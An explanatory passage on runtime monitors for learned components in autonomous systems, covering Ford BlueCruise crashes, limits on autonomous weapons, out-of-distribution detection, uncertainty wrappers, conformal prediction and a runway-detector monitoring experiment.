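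Even a perfect domain detector would not catch every unfamiliar situation. The National Academies point out that a system in an open environment will meet unfamiliar objects while it is still inside its domain. For example, the road, weather and time of day can all be within the permitted conditions when an unexpected object is in the lane.

### Crashes on permitted roads

Ford's BlueCruise is a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while the car steers, brakes and accelerates on highways. According to InsideEVs, Ford claims that it can function on 97% of controlled-access highways in the United States and Canada, more than 130,000 miles of road. Because the automation is partial, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

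*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes that killed three people in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with Ford's BlueCruise system active hit a stationary vehicle. The crashes happened on Interstate 10 in San antonio and Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Ford built BlueCruise for highways of this kind, so restricting the system to such highways would not have prevented either crash.

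The Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that in San Antonio, a Ford was travelling at nearly 75 mph at night when it struck a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The car ahead had just swerved around the Honda. The Ford's driver was looking for a charging station, and the NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation. At 75 mph, a driver who looks away for three seconds covers about 100 m. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the car was doing 72 mph where the limit was 45.

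Neither car braked by itself before the impact, and the NTSB listed the limited ability of the Ford's automation as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. An operational design domain that excluded roads with stopped vehicles would not have helped, because the car would have had to detect the stopped vehicle in time to apply the rule, and it failed to do so.

Other conditions are easier to check. A car measures its own speed, and an up-to-date map can supply the speed limit. The driver's attention is also an operating condition, because partial automation is safe only if somebody is watching the road. Ford's cars monitor the driver, but *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the NTSB found the monitoring missed glances away from the road. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said that drivers using automated systems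 are much more likely than others to look at phones or screens. If so, switching on partial automation makes one of its own operating conditions, the driver's attention, less likely to hold.

Some limits are written down but not enforced. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, was concerned that some of these systems have difficulty detecting stationary objects and that carmakers tell drivers so only in the owner's manual, which many people never read in full. Drivers can then use the system in situations it handles badly without the car warning them or stopping them.

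The NTSB called for federal performance standards, recording of crash data, automatic crash notification and better detection of distracted drivers. It also asked Ford to change BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding. These recommendations have no legal force by themselves. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to the US transport secretary that federal oversight of partial automation was insufficient. At the NTSB's hearing in March, Graham said that the United States had no clear government standards for such systems, so each carmaker's version could differ greatly.

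Ford said that it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as its makers intended and still be active in situations that it cannot handle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating BlueCruise separately.

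Limits on the automation also do not restrict the driver. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's Full Self-Driving system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026). NHTSA is investigating the crash too.

### Limits of area, time and target on weapons

Autonomous weapons raise the same problem with higher stakes. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, so the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes making the consequences more predictable by restricting the weapon's settings, controlling the surroundings in which it operates, and letting people supervise it and intervene.

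The settings include limits on area and time. A weapon that can travel further encounters more varied surroundings, and the longer it operates, the more the situation may differ from what its user knew at the start. Civilians may enter the area, or soldiers may surrender. A short time limit leaves less time for such changes, so it helps even if the weapon cannot detect them. Engineers can program both limits into the weapon, or users can impose them directly, for example by fixing it in place or switching it off remotely after a set period.

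Boulanin and colleagues also describe fail-safe mechanisms that could make the weapon stop, return to a specified place or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. These mechanisms matter most when an enemy jams the communication link, because a supervisor can then no longer intervene.

Limits on targets are less dependable because the weapon has to recognise the target. A target profile, the description a possible target has to match, may use heat, weight, speed or image recognition. A profile for tanks carries less risk than one for vehicles that civilians also drive. But legal protection can change suddenly while the measurable features stay the same. For example, a soldier who surrenders gives off as much heat as before. The report concludes that technical profiles alone are not enough to prevent unlawful attacks, and that weapons aimed at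 people are likely to need closer human control in all circumstances.

Users can make up for part of this weakness by controlling the surroundings. They can declare an exclusion zone at sea and keep civilian ships out of it, or put up barriers and warning signs on land. Armed forces already take such measures when they use sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. But it may be impossible to keep civilians away in a populated area. Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air with experts, and found that probably no single combination of limits would suit every case.

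*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that the same three kinds of control had become widely accepted as practical limits. It quotes a summary that the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons offered as a basis for further talks. The summary would require an operator or commander to exercise judgement by limiting the tasks, target profiles, duration and area of movement in each attack. By 2022, governments broadly agreed that people must keep some control over such weapons but still disagreed about which to ban outright.

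## Detecting inputs and outputs the model should not be trusted on

A delivery robot can be on a permitted pavement in full daylight and still misread the next camera image. To catch such errors, a monitor computes a score from the image, from the numbers inside the model or from the model's output, and rejects the result if the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary inputs they are willing to reject, because they have no representative sample of unfamiliar ones. This method doesn't tell them how many errors the monitor will catch.

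One kind of score is not enough to detect when a model should not be trusted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors caused by gaps in what the model learned. A comparison with the training images could reveal the first kind, but only a check on the model itself has a chance of catching the second.

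### Measuring the image

The simplest monitors check general properties of an image rather than its content. Dario and colleagues built one for their runway detector from four measurements: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each measurement across the training images and marked off the extremes, such as the outer 1%. The monitor flags a new image before the detector runs if any of its four values falls in those extremes.

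Suppose the delivery robot's developers have 5,000 training photographs and measure the average brightness of each on a scale from 0 to 1. The darkest 50 fall below 0.21 and the brightest 50 above 0.83, so the monitor accepts values from 0.21 to 0.83. It rejects an image from an unlit underpass, with a brightness of 0.12, but accepts an image of a sofa dumped on the pavement at noon, with a brightness of 0.55.

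This check rejects 2% of ordinary images, 1% at each end. Four such checks reject between 2% and 8%, depending on how much their rejections overlap, and about 7.8% if they are independent (1 − 0.98⁴). At 7.8%, a robot that takes ten pictures a second would reject about 2,800 an hour even when nothing is wrong. Its designers could widen the limits, which lets more odd images through, or make the robot react only after several rejections in a row, which delays the response. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* lists alert fatigue among the main problems practitioners report, and traces it to thresholds set without knowledge of what is normal.

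The sofa passes because the four measurements describe the picture as a whole. The method also checks each measurement separately, so it misses unusual combinations, such as a fairly dark image with many sharp edges.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it, can respond to more of the content. Its score is the average squared difference between the original and restored images. Because the network has learned to restore only training images, it should do badly on unfamiliar ones. Hodge and colleagues note that the score is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution. The network may also restore an unfamiliar object well if its textures are familiar.

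### Confidence and energy

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each possible label. The softmax function then turns these scores into values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these values serves as the confidence score, and the monitor rejects the label if it is too low.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If the robot's classifier gives "clear" a score of 8 and "blocked" a score of 3, its confidence in "clear" is 99.3%. If it gives them 2 and −3, its confidence is again 99.3%, although the image produced a much weaker response. The energy score keeps this information by using the denominator of the softmax formula:

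E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The energy is about −8 for the strong response and −2 for the weak one. According to Hodge and colleagues, this score reflects how common similar inputs are, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. Developers might set a threshold so that 95% of the ordinary images they held back from training fall below it.

An image that produces a strong response for the wrong label gets acceptable values on both scores. Object detectors have a further problem, because they attach a confidence score only to the objects they find. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested reports a runway only if its confidence exceeds 0.695, a value chosen to balance false detections against missed ones. A runway that scores 0.6 is left out of the output, so a monitor that reads only the output has no score to check for it.

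### Distances and boxes inside the model

A network that labels images first computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called features. A monitor can record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them.

The Mahalanobis distance d takes into account how much each feature normally varies. With h for the features of the new image, μ for their average over a class of training images and Σ for their covariance (how they vary separately and together), the formula is

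d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

For unrelated features, d² is calculated by dividing each deviation by that feature's usual spread, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose one feature has a spread of 1 and another a spread of 10, and a new image deviates by 5 in both. Then d² is 25 + 0.25. Almost all of it comes from the first feature, because a deviation of 5 is five times that feature's usual spread but only half the second's.

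This distance works best if the features of each class form a single rounded cluster. A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training examples, but it has to store training examples and search them for every new image. With either method, developers can again choose the threshold that accepts, say, 95% of ordinary images.

Box abstraction replaces the distance with a yes-or-no test. Dario and colleagues ran their detector on the training images, kept only the features of correct detections, and divided them into groups. The monitor encloses each group in a box that spans the group's range in every feature, and rejects a new detection if its features lie outside all the boxes. Grouping lets the monitor reject points that lie between groups. Suppose correct detections have either a first feature of 1 to 3 and a second of 10 to 12, or a first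 of 7 to 9 and a second of 2 to 4. A single box would accept the point (5, 7), which resembles neither group, while two boxes would reject it.

The test takes only a few comparisons, but a wrong detection passes if its features fall inside a box. The test also cannot catch a missed runway, because there are no features to check. During a landing, an empty result is suspicious because a runway should always be in view. The monitor cannot treat an empty result from a pedestrian detector as an alarm, since it is normal for no pedestrians to be present.

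Dario and colleagues classify all such methods as checks on the model rather than on the input. Unusual features may come from an unusual image or from an error the model makes on an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Novelty that leaves no trace

Every monitor that uses a network's features depends on what the network has learned to represent. The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they represent only the aspects of an image that their training task requires, which for a classifier are the ones that help tell its classes apart.

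Suppose the delivery robot's classifier has learned to recognise a blocked pavement by the upright shapes of people, bins and parked bicycles. The robot then comes to freshly poured concrete, which is flat and grey like the paving around it. If the network converts both surfaces into the same features, every score the monitor computes from those features will also be the same, so no distance measure or threshold applied to them can separate the wet concrete from the dry pavement.

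Networks can also learn without labels, by capturing whatever varies across the training images. Networks trained this way usually represent more, but the National Academies argue that the same limit applies: if a new kind of object differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in training, the network will not detect that difference. The object may still stand out in some other way. Hodge and colleagues describe a related "feature gap", in which two things have very different meanings but similar shapes or textures.

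Developers try to reduce the problem by training on more varied data, though they cannot guarantee that the data vary in every respect that will matter. A more sensitive threshold does not help. A source of information outside the network, such as a list of closed pavements from the city's roadworks department, might help. The argument shows that some novelty can be invisible, but not how often this happens.

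### Disagreement between models and over time

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. All receive the same image, and the score is how much their answers differ. If five classifiers put the probability of a blocked pavement at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, they disagree too much for their average of 0.52 to justify continuing to drive. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running one network several times, with different randomly chosen parts switched off each time.

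An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computing power of one, and all five may make the same mistake in January if the developers trained them on the same summer photographs. Varying the network designs makes such shared errors less likely. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, and suitable mainly for checking a model before it is used or for systems with modest safety requirements.

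A monitor can also compare a single model's outputs over time. If the model detects a pedestrian in one frame, not in the next, and again in the third, it probably missed the pedestrian in the second frame. These monitors check for objects that flicker, labels that switch, and bounding boxes with impossible shapes or positions. Experts on the application have to write most of the rules, and the monitors miss errors that persist from frame to frame.

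Repeated images of the same object can also reduce uncertainty, but by how much depends on whether the errors are related. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares three simple ways of combining the estimates for successive images of a traffic sign. If the error probabilities for three images are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, multiplying them gives 0.002. This is justified only if the errors are independent, which they would not be if a dirty lens affected all three images. Taking the lowest value gives 0.1 but tends to select overly optimistic estimates. Taking the highest gives 0.2, which is cautious, but additional images can then never lower the estimate.

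*Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) describes monitors that predict hazards instead of detecting every error. A car that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and stops has made an error without causing a hazard. Sharifi trained networks to forecast from the operating context whether the system was about to break a safety requirement, and tested them in simulations of a taxiing aircraft and a car. This approach ignores harmless errors and may give some warning time, but the forecaster is also a learned component and can make mistakes.

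### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper treats the model as a closed box and uses two other models to estimate the probability that the current output is wrong. This estimate can be read as an error rate, whereas a confidence score of 0.9 from the model itself does not mean that the model is right nine times out of ten.

A quality model uses conditions that make the task harder, such as rain, darkness or a steamed-up lens, to divide the learned model's intended scope into regions with similar error rates. The division is made with a decision tree. Developers then count the learned model's errors in each region, using calibration data not used in training. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper limit at a stated level of confidence, so the wrapper reports a figure higher than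 the observed error rate. For example, if the learned model made no errors on 300 calibration images taken in light rain, the true error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. With only 30 images and no errors, the limit would be 9.5%.

A scope model estimates the probability that the system is being used outside its intended scope. It could use a simple location check, or it could measure how similar current conditions are to those in the development data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* combines the two kinds of estimate by assuming the worst, namely that the model is always wrong outside its scope:

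u = e·(1 − s) + s

Here e is the error probability within the scope, and s is the probability of being outside it. If e is 1% and s is 2%, the combined uncertainty u is just under 3%.

The same paper calculates how much a monitor can contribute to a safety argument. In its example, a component may overlook a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. If 0.05% of uses are out of scope, the model's own error rate may be no higher than 0.15%. The developers then add a monitor that catches 85 of about 200 errors in testing, or more than 40%. At a confidence level of 99.99%, they can claim only that it catches about 30%, which raises the permitted error rate to 0.21%. If one test label in a thousand may be wrong, the permitted rate falls to 0.11%, so the label errors outweigh the monitor's benefit.

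Domain experts can read a wrapper's decision tree and check whether its divisions make sense, which they cannot do with a neural network's features. But the uncertainty estimate can jump when a reading crosses from one region to the next, and it reflects only the conditions someone chose to measure. A dumped sofa or wet concrete gets the same estimate as any other object in the same light and weather. The calibration data must also match real use. Groß and colleagues had no weather records for their traffic-sign photographs, so they added nine simulated defects, including haze, backlight and dirt, in combinations based on German weather data and street locations.

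They also extended the wrapper to use a series of outputs. If a model reads the same sign as 50, 50, 80 and 50, the combined answer is 50. The extended tree can use the number of outputs, how many of them agree with the combined answer, how many different values they contain, and how certain the agreeing outputs were. It learns from calibration data how reliable such agreement is, without having to assume that the errors are independent.

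A standard wrapper's estimates stay fixed after calibration. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a way to keep updating them while the model runs in "shadow mode", where its outputs are recorded but control nothing. The method divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations. For example, combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight. Each situation has its own record of successes and failures and an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a pass-or-fail result. After 98 observations in dry daylight the uncertainty is 2%, but after two on windy, rainy nights it is still 50%. If the system is only 70% sure that it is raining, it splits each observation 70/30 between the rainy and dry situations. The method shows where evidence is lacking, but it assumes that the failure rate within each situation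 is roughly constant.

### Conformal prediction

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names conformal prediction as another way to add a statistical guarantee from outside the model. This method returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the true label with a chosen probability.

Suppose the robot's developers accept a failure rate α of 10%. They collect n labelled images that the model has not seen and compute r = 1 − p for each, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They sort these scores and take as the threshold q the one at position

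k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images, k is 90. In operation, the monitor returns every label whose score is no higher than q. If q is 0.7, that means every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image rated 0.9 "clear" and 0.1 "blocked" yields "clear" alone. One rated 0.65 and 0.35 yields both labels, and the robot can slow down or stop.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which gives the guarantee. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both labels.

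A monitor can meet an overall guarantee and still miss every dangerous case. If only 5% of images show a blocked pavement, it could leave out "blocked" every time and still be right 95% of the time. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a separate threshold for each label, which limits the share of unsafe cases that the monitor misses. A usable threshold requires at least nine unsafe examples for a 10% miss rate and at least 999 for 0.1%.

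The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that new inputs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration images. A change of season or city can break this assumption. Even when it holds, the guaranteed rate is an average over many inputs. Marques and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can use a finite amount of data to guarantee the same rate for every individual input. They partly compensate by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current scene.

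### Large pretrained models as monitors

Models trained on vast collections of images and text can recognise many more things than a robot's own classifier, so they may represent differences that the classifier ignores. CLIP, one such model, converts images and sentences into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Hodge and colleagues describe a driving monitor that compares camera images with phrases such as "clear, bright, and open roads" and flags scenes that do not fit. Somebody has to choose these phrases in advance, and Hodge and colleagues also warn that slight noise or a minor change of setting can make such models' accuracy collapse.

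Marques and colleagues drew a car's planned path onto its front camera image and asked vision-language models whether the path was safe. In a driving simulator, Qwen flagged only 4.6% of the paths that would have led to a collision within 2.5 seconds, and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features and calibrated its scores with their version of conformal prediction. The resulting monitors flagged 89.6% (Qwen) and 88.4% (Cosmos) of such paths, close to the 90% target.

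They also raised false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. With Qwen, about three in four alarms were false, in a test where 16% of the paths were unsafe. Ordinary driving contains far fewer imminent collisions, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. Because the test scenarios were new to the monitor, exchangeability may not have held. The results were also sensitive to some of the method's settings.

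Large models are also slow and computationally demanding to run alongside a moving robot. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) therefore run them occasionally during normal operation to identify possible failures and safe places to go. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner finds a route to one of those places. The monitor must still be fast enough to trigger the planner in time.

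Large pretrained models control some robots by turning images and instructions into movements. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies small, simple probes to such a model's internal values to detect when a task has gone off course. In simulated and real manipulation tasks, the probes matched or outperformed monitors that used a separate vision-language model, without the extra computation that model requires. However, the probes can only use information that the controlling model represents.

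*OGAM* (2026) compares a robot's progress with earlier successful attempts at a task, aligning the stages so that a slow attempt does not count as a failure. It uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for stopping from successful attempts alone, aiming to stop no more than 5% of them. In failed attempts with a 20-second limit, it typically stopped the robot after 5 to 12 seconds. That saves time on a manipulation task but may be too slow for driving, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m in 5 seconds.

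## How reliable the monitors are on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers test a monitor's reliability by running it on images whose correct answers they know. They count how many of the model's errors the monitor rejects and how many correct outputs it rejects. In April 2026, Dario and colleagues published such a test of three monitors for the same runway detector.

### The runway experiment

The detector is a small version of YOLOv5, which the team trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The monitors work in series, starting with an operational design domain (ODD) monitor that checks the aircraft's recorded position and attitude against the landing cone. Then an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares four general measurements of the image with those of the training images. If both accept the image, the detector runs, and a model-scope monitor applies box abstraction to the features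 behind each detection.

The test set contains 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. The output for an image is wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that does not match the runway's true box. The boxes match if the area they share is at least 0.7 of the area they cover together, whereas most applications require only 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width to one side scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, and counts as wrong, so some of the errors are near misses.

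The test uses three measures. Let f(x) be the detector's output for image x, Ω(x) the true answer, n the number of images, and m(x) the monitor's decision (1 to reject, 0 to accept). With # for "the number of", they are

Safety gain: SG = #{x : f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 1} / n

Residual hazard: RH = #{x : f(x) ≠ Ω(x) and m(x) = 0} / n

Availability cost: AC = #{x : f(x) = Ω(x) and m(x) = 1} / n

SG, RH and AC are each a share of all images. SG and RH add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures. The share of images that the monitor rejects is SG + AC, and the error rate among accepted images is RH / (1 − SG − AC).

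| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
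| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The three monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, stopping nearly half of the errors, but they reject about 41% of all images (0.097 + 0.311). About 17.7% of the images they accept still lead to errors (0.105/0.592), compared with 20.2% of all images without the monitors. An aircraft that relied only on accepted images would therefore be only slightly safer than one that relied on every image.

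Most of the fall in residual hazard comes from using the detector less. A monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would have cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to about 0.120 (0.202 × 0.592). The three real monitors cut it to 0.105.

The model-scope monitor was best at choosing which images to reject. Predictions were wrong for about 38% of the images it rejected, compared with 21% for the OOD monitor and 20% across the whole test set. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 28% to 41% but barely changed the error rate among accepted images.

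The ODD monitor's rejections should be considered separately. It rejected a fifth of the images because the aircraft was outside the landing cone, where the detector was never guaranteed to work. Of the remaining images, the other two monitors rejected about a quarter, which lowered the error rate from 19.6% to 17.7%.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and each image contains one runway, so it must have been wrong on at least 21.9% of images, but the published error rate is 20.2%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

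Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary, since each catches errors the others miss. They also conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

### Noise, fog and frosted glass

The team then altered the test images in five ways (brightening, defocus, frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise), each at three levels of severity, producing 15 new versions of the set. They left out the ODD monitor because altering an image does not change the aircraft's recorded position.

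The OOD monitor reacted very differently to different kinds of damage. The percentages below again follow from the published measures.

| Damage | Errors without a monitor | Images the OOD monitor rejects | Share of errors it misses | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | Almost no images left |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 4% | 23% |
| Severe frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 30% | 44% |
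| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 63% | 26% |
| Mild defocus | 24.6% | 34.0% | 70% | 26% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 85% | 41% |

Under mild Gaussian noise, which randomly alters every pixel, the monitor let no errors through, but it accepted only about four of the 2,212 images, even though the detector was right on 68% of the full set. While such noise lasts, the monitor has almost the same effect as switching the detector off.

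Medium frosted blur made the detector wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor missed about 85% of those errors. It rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected when nothing was wrong. The blur nearly doubled the error rate but must have left the four measurements mostly within their usual ranges. The detector was wrong slightly more often on the images the monitor accepted than on all the blurred images.

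In most rows of the table, the error rate among accepted images is close to or above the rate without a monitor. The OOD monitor can detect a change in the camera or the weather, but among images degraded in the same way, it can barely separate those the detector gets wrong from those it gets right.

The model-scope monitor had the opposite weakness. Under severe noise the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor let 94% of those errors through, although it had been the most selective monitor on ordinary images. One likely reason is that noise makes the detector miss runways altogether, which leaves no features to check. Dario and colleagues point out that such monitors depend on the model they guard, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor. They recommend filtering out clearly damaged images first, and consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such damage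 is rare in practice. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but fog is an ordinary part of flying, and an aircraft may stay in it for the whole approach.

### Unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error

Guérin and colleagues would have predicted the weak results on ordinary images. To test their claim that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three collections of ordinary images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on each pairing, which made 54 scenarios. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object. Others were brightened, blurred, pixelated or deliberately altered to fool the network.

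Even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the scenarios with new kinds of objects, because the network also makes mistakes on ordinary images. It did worse on the altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on what they measured. Box abstraction clearly caught the most model errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who picks a monitor by its score on an OOD benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one. They want researchers to score monitors by the errors they catch, and to fit them only to training images that the model classifies correctly. The second change raised the share of errors caught by a box monitor from 75% to 77% without making its rejections noticeably less accurate. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* also judges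 monitors by the model's errors.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) extend the objection from the model to the whole system in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart in simulation, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, but the network often kept the pole upright. On average, it did well with heavier and lighter poles, and less well with stronger gravity and some pole lengths. An alarm for every unfamiliar movement would often have interrupted the system when it was in no danger.

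They propose monitoring the danger itself. In the pole example, the system is safe if the pole stays within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The margin over the next 20 steps is

ρ = min over t of min(12 − |angle at t|, 2.4 − |position at t|)

If the pole tilts by at most 9° and the cart strays by at most 1.5 units, they stay within their limits by 3° and 0.9 units. The margin ρ is the smaller number, 0.9. A negative ρ means that the system will break a limit. A learned model predicts the movement, and the monitor raises an alarm if ρ might fall below zero.

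The prediction can itself fail in unfamiliar conditions, so Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the width of its predicted range after each observation:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the acceptable miss rate, δₜ is the rate the monitor currently aims for, and γ is the step size. The error eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next range. The long-run miss rate approaches δ without any assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

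The guarantee applies only to the long-run miss rate. With a target of 10%, a starting value of 10% and a step size of 0.01, it allows a miss rate of up to 19% over the first 1,000 predictions. A vehicle could crash well before the average settles. The method also assumes that the monitor knows the map, the obstacles and the system's own state without error, so it would not help a delivery robot whose camera model has failed to see an obstacle.

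There is still a good argument for keeping OOD detection. Developers test a model on data like its training data, and Hodge and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind the model no longer hold when the distribution shifts. An output may still be correct, but the test results no longer support relying on it. On this view, it is reasonable for a monitor to reject outputs on unfamiliar inputs, even if some of them are correct.

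The runway results partly support both sides. When severe noise ruined most of the detector's outputs, unfamiliarity was an excellent warning sign and the model's own features were nearly useless. On ordinary images, which would make up most of the system's inputs, unfamiliarity was hardly better than chance.

### Benchmark results

Guérin and colleagues asked what a perfect OOD detector could achieve, but real detectors are far from perfect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set each monitor's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary images. Monitors based on the classifier's confidence, energy or similar scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

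When an image shows something outside the classifier's categories, any label the classifier gives is wrong, so every such image the monitor accepts is an undetected error.

The researchers attribute the failures to using scores that measure how clearly the classifier favours one label, when people want to know whether an image is unfamiliar. Ordinary photographs that show two labelled objects at once can get low confidence scores, which made them hard to tell from unfamiliar images. A classifier can also give an unfamiliar image a very high confidence score. Photographs of striped textures, for example, received scores no different from those of ordinary images.

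Distances between features also fail when the network hasn't learned the features that set an unfamiliar input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance gave a dog a higher score than an image from the three known categories 53.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

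Researchers trained a simple classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to test whether a better formula could help. A real monitor could not be trained this way because it would not have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not completely separate the two groups on the harder sets, so no score computed from those features could eliminate all of the error.

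They also examined the usual remedies:

- Larger models trained on more data do better, but slowly. On a difficult benchmark, even the largest one tested was left with an error of more than 5% that no formula could remove, because some unfamiliar images produced features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones.
- Ensembles and similar methods measure how unsure the models are because they have seen too little data. As the amount of ordinary data grows, the models come to agree with each other, on unfamiliar images as well.
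- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions.
- An extra category for "anything else" works only if the examples resemble what turns up later. A network that had learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra category but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

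Some benchmark scores may overstate the danger because they measure only whether a monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs, not whether the model gets those inputs wrong. In one language test, monitors accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs from a second collection, SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels as the training collection, so the model may well have answered many of the pairs correctly.

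Monitors that look for shifts across a whole data stream have a similar problem. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for raising many alarms over shifts that do not reduce the model's performance.

### Tests on robots

Monitors have done better on some physical robots, where the readings are simpler than photographs. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It learns the normal pattern of the robot's joint and motion readings from simulation, then checks the actual readings against that pattern 50 times a second. The team set the monitor's thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot.

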